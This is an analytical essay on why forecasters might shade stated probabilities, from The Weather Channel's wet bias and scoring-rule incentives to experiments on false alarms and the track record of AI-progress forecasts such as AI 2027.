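If viewers simply mind misses more than false alarms, a forecaster who wants to please them should distort every forecast in a predictable way. As before, p is the chance of rain the forecaster believes and q is the chance they state. Viewers who mind misses more multiply the Brier penalty for a wet day, (1−q)², by a and the penalty for a dry day, q², by a smaller number, b. The expected penalty is then

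ap(1−q)² + b(1−p)q²,

which is lowest when

q = ap / (ap + b(1−p)).

If a equals b, the best answer is q = p, and honesty pays. Otherwise the forecaster multiplies the odds of rain by a/b:

q/(1−q) = (a/b) × p/(1−p).

A 5.5% chance has odds of 0.058, and a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Raising a forecast from 5.5% to 20% requires a/b to be about 4.3, so viewers would have to mind a miss about four times as much as an equally large false alarm. With the same ratio, a forecaster would turn a 60% chance into about 87%.

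For each stated chance, the table shows how often it should have rained if the channel had followed this rule. The last column gives the observed rate for 20% forecasts. The other forecasts passed Bickel and Kim's calibration test, so for them the column gives the range in which the observed rate must have fallen.

| Stated chance, same day | Rain expected if a/b = 4.3 | Rain observed |
|---|---|---|
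| 20% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 13% | between 36% and 44% |
| 60% | 26% | between 55% and 65% |
| 80% | 48% | between 76% and 84% |

The model fails badly everywhere except at the point used to fit it. It also fails on the 2008–2010 data, in which rain followed 84% of the channel's 70% forecasts one day ahead in the warm season. The model could explain this only if viewers minded false alarms more than twice as much as misses.

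An incentive that applies only to low chances explains the bias better. Suppose viewers complain only when it rains after a forecast below 20%, because they took it to mean they could leave the umbrella at home, and each complaint adds a fixed penalty k to the forecaster's Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5.5% can avoid an expected penalty of 0.055k by saying 20%, but this raises the expected Brier score by 0.145², or 0.021. Saying 20% therefore gives a lower expected total if k is more than about 0.38. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% has no reason to report a different number.

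This version explains why the channel's low forecasts were too wet while its middle ones were accurate. It doesn't fit perfectly, because a forecaster with the same k would also turn every 10% into 20%, yet the channel published thousands of 10% forecasts. The editing tool, with its cutoff at 29%, also distorts mainly the low end. The calibration record is therefore evidence against a constant dislike of misses, but we can't tell from it whether the cause was a rule for low chances or the editing tool.

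A scoring rule can penalize errors in one direction more than the other and still reward honest forecasts. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many proper scoring rules do this. The weights a and b encourage dishonesty because they make the Brier score improper.

Forecasters can also have an honest reason to raise a very low chance of rain. A reader commenting on Cook's *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* points out that when a model gives almost no chance of rain, the real chance depends mostly on whether the model is wrong. A sensible forecaster would therefore give a higher number than the model does. But the adjusted forecast should match how often it actually rains, and when the channel forecast a 20% chance for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time.

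### Reputation and contests

Economists have studied other reasons for forecasters to misstate their beliefs, mostly in finance. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines several of them in one model, including the wish to seem well informed and the wish to win an accuracy contest. These two motives push forecasts in opposite directions.

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed hopes the outcome will make their private information look accurate. They know this information is imperfect, so the outcome will probably be closer to normal than it suggests. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, the forecaster does best to shift the forecast towards the base rate. For rain, with a base rate of about 20%, that would mean raising a 5% forecast and lowering a 70% forecast.

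The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts from 2008–2010 roughly fit this pattern, since its 20% forecasts were too high and its 70% forecasts too low. This is only suggestive evidence for the theory, because caution or poor use of the available data would produce the same errors, and the theory was built for forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. The theory also predicts that forecasts will become vaguer instead of biased once the audience learns to expect the shading.

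In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation motive in a laboratory. Evaluators compared each report with the outcome and judged how well informed the reporter was. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. This would fit a weather forecaster who reports a 50% chance of rain more honestly than a 5% chance, but it doesn't explain why forecasters would err towards rain.

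*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes work by Lichtendahl and Winkler, who found that two forecasters competing for rank typically want to report more extreme chances than they believe. A forecaster who matches a rival can't beat them, so a more extreme forecast can improve the chance of winning even though it worsens the expected score. On a day with a 5% chance of rain, that forecaster would be tempted to say 0%. Competing on accuracy would therefore tend to produce a dry bias when rain is unlikely, as in the Oklahoma City forecasts, and can't explain why The Weather Channel said 20%.

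### How far the motive reaches

When The Weather Channel forecast a low chance of rain, it overstated that chance, and one of its own meteorologists said that removing the bias would probably cause trouble. No one has shown how much of the bias came from that concern. Bickel and Kim compared the published forecasts with the weather. To tell how much of the bias came from the forecasters' motives and how much from the software, they would also have needed the computers' original figures and a record of what each forecaster changed and why.

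The case for a deliberate bias across the industry is weaker still. Silver wrote that most commercial forecasts are biased and "probably deliberately so", but people who repeat the claim tend to leave out "probably". CustomWeather's forecasts, moreover, were too dry. Its founder, Geoff Flint, told Bickel and colleagues that its long-range forecasts showed an odd pattern because the data didn't include usable chances of rain, so the company had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals.

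Silver might reasonably reply that CustomWeather sells mainly to other businesses, while the bias is supposed to be worst in forecasts for the public. But that reply limits the theory to companies that answer directly to viewers, and The Weather Channel is the only one of those with both a large calibration record and an admitted motive.

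## Whether to shade a probability, in weather and in forecasts about AI

The argument for overstating a low chance of rain is that people misread small numbers. Many who hear "5%" will assume it won't rain, leave their coats at home and get soaked one time in twenty. If the forecaster says 20%, more of them will prepare, so the false number could lead them to a better decision than the true one. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites psychological research in which people sometimes treated chances near zero as no risk.

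### Who gains and who loses

The effect of shading a forecast depends on the user's cost–loss ratio, which is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Taking the precaution saves money on average when the chance of rain exceeds this ratio. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5.5% on each of 100 days, which is how often it rained after The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 20%. A market trader can cover her stall for 1 a day, and rain on an uncovered stall would cost her 10. Her ratio is 10%, so with an honest forecast she leaves the stall uncovered and loses about 55 over the 100 days. If she believes a forecast of 20%, she covers the stall every day and pays 100.

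A bookseller on the next stall would lose 33 in the rain. His ratio is 3%, so he should cover his books every day, which costs 100 in total. But he ignores any chance below 10%, so with honest forecasts he leaves the books out and loses about 180. If the forecast is 20%, he covers them and saves about 80. The table also includes a trader with little to lose and a second bookseller, who takes small chances seriously.

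| Loss if caught in the rain | Ignores chances below 10%? | Total cost with 5.5% forecasts | Total cost with 20% forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Makes no difference | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | Makes no difference | 55 | 100 |
| 33 | No | 100 | 100 |
| 33 | Yes | 181.5 | 100 |

Shading helps only people who have a lot to lose and ignore small chances. It harms anyone with a cost-loss ratio between 5.5% and 20% who believes the forecast. In a town with only the two kinds of trader whose costs change, shading would lower total costs if more than about 36% of them were like the first bookseller. A forecaster who shades is assuming, usually without realizing it, that the share is high enough.

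The benefit also lasts only as long as people believe the number. A bookseller who notices that rain follows only one in twenty of the 20% forecasts will start to ignore those too, and the forecaster would then have to say 40%. Shading also hides information. If the forecaster says 20% both when the true chance is 5.5% and when it really is 20%, the first trader can't tell when covering her stall is worthwhile.

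### Experiments on false alarms and trust

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether too many warnings make people stop heeding them. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. All the students saw a temperature forecast, and all but a control group also received advice from a computer aid.

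The researchers varied how cautious the aid's advice was. For some groups it advised salting at a 10% chance of freezing, and for others at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing. The table uses the full results in LeClerc, which cover 354 of the 388 participants. The costs are the average expected cost per night of people's choices, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them.

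| Aid advised salting at | Nights it advised salting | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

The aid that advised salting at 10% is the closest match to a wet-biased forecaster. People who received its advice without the probability did no better than the control group, and both groups had an average cost of $1,084. They also trusted the forecasts slightly less than people with the 20% aid did (2.29 against 2.42 on a six-point scale).

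Stating the probability helped much more than reducing false alarms. It cut the average cost for people with the 20% aid by $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. Moving the aid's threshold from 20% to 30%, without showing the probability, did not significantly change cost, trust or compliance.

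The participants were students with an average age of 19, playing for a few dollars. The researchers exaggerated the advice but not the probability, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a 20% forecast when the true chance is 5.5%. Someone who took precautions after every such forecast would face false alarms 94.5% of the time, far more often than anyone in the experiment did.

LeClerc also reports the best evidence for shading. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw this number salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, and they made worse decisions. One possible remedy is to compare the risk with its usual level. By one estimate, a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer is about 1.25%, which may not sound alarming, but it is almost six times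 a non-smoker's. Such comparisons can make people overcautious too, but they don't misstate the chance.

A later experiment in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) supports the same conclusion. In each of 100 rounds, participants either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round but averaged 50%. There were eight groups of 30 people, and the cost was 25 tokens in four groups and 75 in the other four. Participants saw the probability, a recommendation, both or neither.

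When protection cost 75 tokens, the sensible habit was to take the risk, so a warning was useful only if it led people to break that habit. Probabilities did this better than recommendations alone, which lost more of their influence after false alarms. Recommendations were better at keeping people to the habit when it was right. Showing both gave most of the benefits of each. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained how they worked out the recommendations, but found little evidence that an explanation could replace the probabilities.

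### Honesty, accuracy and usefulness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well it matches the weather, and value is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. A forecaster who shades a probability gives up consistency in the hope of increasing value.

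Murphy showed by example that reducing consistency affects both quality and value. But quality and value don't always rise together. The bookseller who ignores small chances, for example, saves money with a less accurate forecast. Leaving out the uncertainty is also inconsistent. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain but says only that it will rain has not reported what they believe. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as calling this practice "an extreme form of inconsistency".

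Outsiders can measure quality from a record of forecasts and rainfall, but they can't measure consistency because they don't know what the forecaster believed. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to describe their work on forecast verification, and wrote that they could not say anything about consistency. Bruce Rose's remark that The Weather Channel would be in trouble without a bias is therefore so important to the case against the channel.

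Forecasters can state the honest probability and give advice separately, to try to increase value without giving up consistency. For example, a forecaster could say, "There is a 5% chance of rain. Cover anything that water would ruin." The trader with 10 to lose can then leave her stall open and lose about 55 in total, and the bookseller can cover his books for 100. Their combined cost is about 155, compared with 200 when the forecaster shades the probability and about 237 when the forecaster gives only the honest number.

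The bookseller may still ignore the advice. In the road-salting experiment, people who saw both the advice and the probability had an average cost of $991. Following the 20% aid every night would have cost $920. The forecaster must also say whom the advice is for, because a forecaster doesn't know what each listener stands to lose.

### Pressures on forecasts of AI

People who forecast AI have reasons to shade their probabilities in both directions. Someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe may feel that exaggerating the danger is safer than missing it. AI companies benefit when investors and customers expect fast progress. For that reason, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company leaders' predictions are weak evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that broadly matches human abilities, will arrive.

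Experts may also play down their beliefs for fear of looking alarmist. *‘Deaf Ears’* (Mackie, 2016) describes how agencies that warn of floods and bushfires don't want to leave people unprepared, but may delay or soften a warning to avoid being accused of causing panic. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspected that social pressure had pushed some AI forecasts towards later dates, but admitted that the idea was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

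These possible motives don't show that any particular person shaded a forecast. Correcting for a suspected bias can also go wrong. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. At the time, he generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard AI tests, and moved the date to about 2050. By April 2025 his date for AGI was 2031.

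### How AI forecasts have turned out

If AI forecasters had a wet bias, AI would have progressed more slowly than they predicted. Most of the recent evidence shows the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

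Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

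Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on overall employment and economic growth so far, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to review after seeing the results, which could make the pattern of underestimation look stronger than it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided that problem by setting its questions in advance. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict technology, climate, war and other threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

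| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and a correction that improved their AI forecasts would have made their climate forecasts worse.

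Other sets of AI predictions show some signs of overestimating progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions. Five had settled by August 2026, and four of those were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Such a list will naturally contain more extreme predictions than a survey does. Someone who follows AI through headlines could therefore conclude that forecasters exaggerate, even though most surveyed forecasters were too cautious.

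None of this shows who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The people who best predicted the next three years were not consistently more worried or less worried than the others.

### AI 2027 and the most likely year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans in 2027. According to the group, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at the time was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. A reader could easily take the title to mean that they saw a 50% chance of the scenario's events happening by 2027.

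The year in the title was close to the mode, the most likely year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

The authors disclosed the difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He also admitted that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds by comparing the 2027 mode with their newer medians. The AI Futures Project called this an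 error but acknowledged that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently.

A forecaster who publishes a most likely year can be reporting exactly what they believe, so doing this isn't shading. But a reader who mistakes that year for a median will overestimate the probability that the event happens by then, just as if the forecaster had shaded it.

Progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They estimated that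 AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so they had become too cautious, even though their scenario was one of the most aggressive about AI.

### Why rain is easier to check

A checker can detect a wet bias with fairly few forecasts if they are independent. For the margin in the 99% test that Bickel and Kim used to be as small as the gap between 20% and 5.5%, the checker needs

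N = 2.576² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.145² ≈ 50.

Even then, the test would detect the bias a little less than half the time, because the number of wet days varies by chance. With 100 forecasts, it would detect the bias about 95% of the time. The Weather Channel gave about 11 same-day forecasts of 20% every day across 42 cities, so Bickel and Kim could collect 100 in under two weeks. They would need longer to allow for storms that affected several cities at once.

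AI forecasters have far fewer results to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament resolved four AI questions in three years, and its next batch won't resolve until 2030. The same improvements in AI models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent. Forecasts of a global catastrophe are even harder to check, because a forecaster can't collect 100 examples.

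AI forecasts can also change what they are meant to predict. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a frightening AI forecast might persuade governments to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their 2027 forecast that no one would deliberately slow progress much. If someone does, the forecast's failure to come true won't show that it was wrong.

Since outsiders can't easily detect shading in AI forecasts, forecasters need to make their work easier to check. They can start by publishing dated probabilities and returning to them. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast that, by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published on 5 March, that a new model had already reached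 about 12 hours and that her forecasts felt "much too conservative". The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but readers could see what she had predicted and why she changed her mind.

A record also needs a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters no reason to state a chance they don't believe. Marking predictions only as hits or misses treats someone who gave a failed prediction a 55% chance the same as someone who gave it 99%. Forecasters should also disclose their interests, including shares in AI companies, jobs at them and campaigning for particular policies. Readers can then look for errors in the direction that would serve those interests, though having an interest doesn't make a forecast wrong.

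Finally, forecasters can keep the probability separate from the recommendation. Lifland and colleagues' November post gives their forecast and then calls for an urgent pause in frontier AI development. They may be right about both, but readers who oppose a pause may suspect them of choosing the forecast to support it. A forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and fears that politicians will treat 5% as zero, can say "5%" and then explain why that is enough to justify an expensive precaution. Critics can then dispute the cost of the precaution or the size of the loss without guessing whether the forecaster meant 5%.
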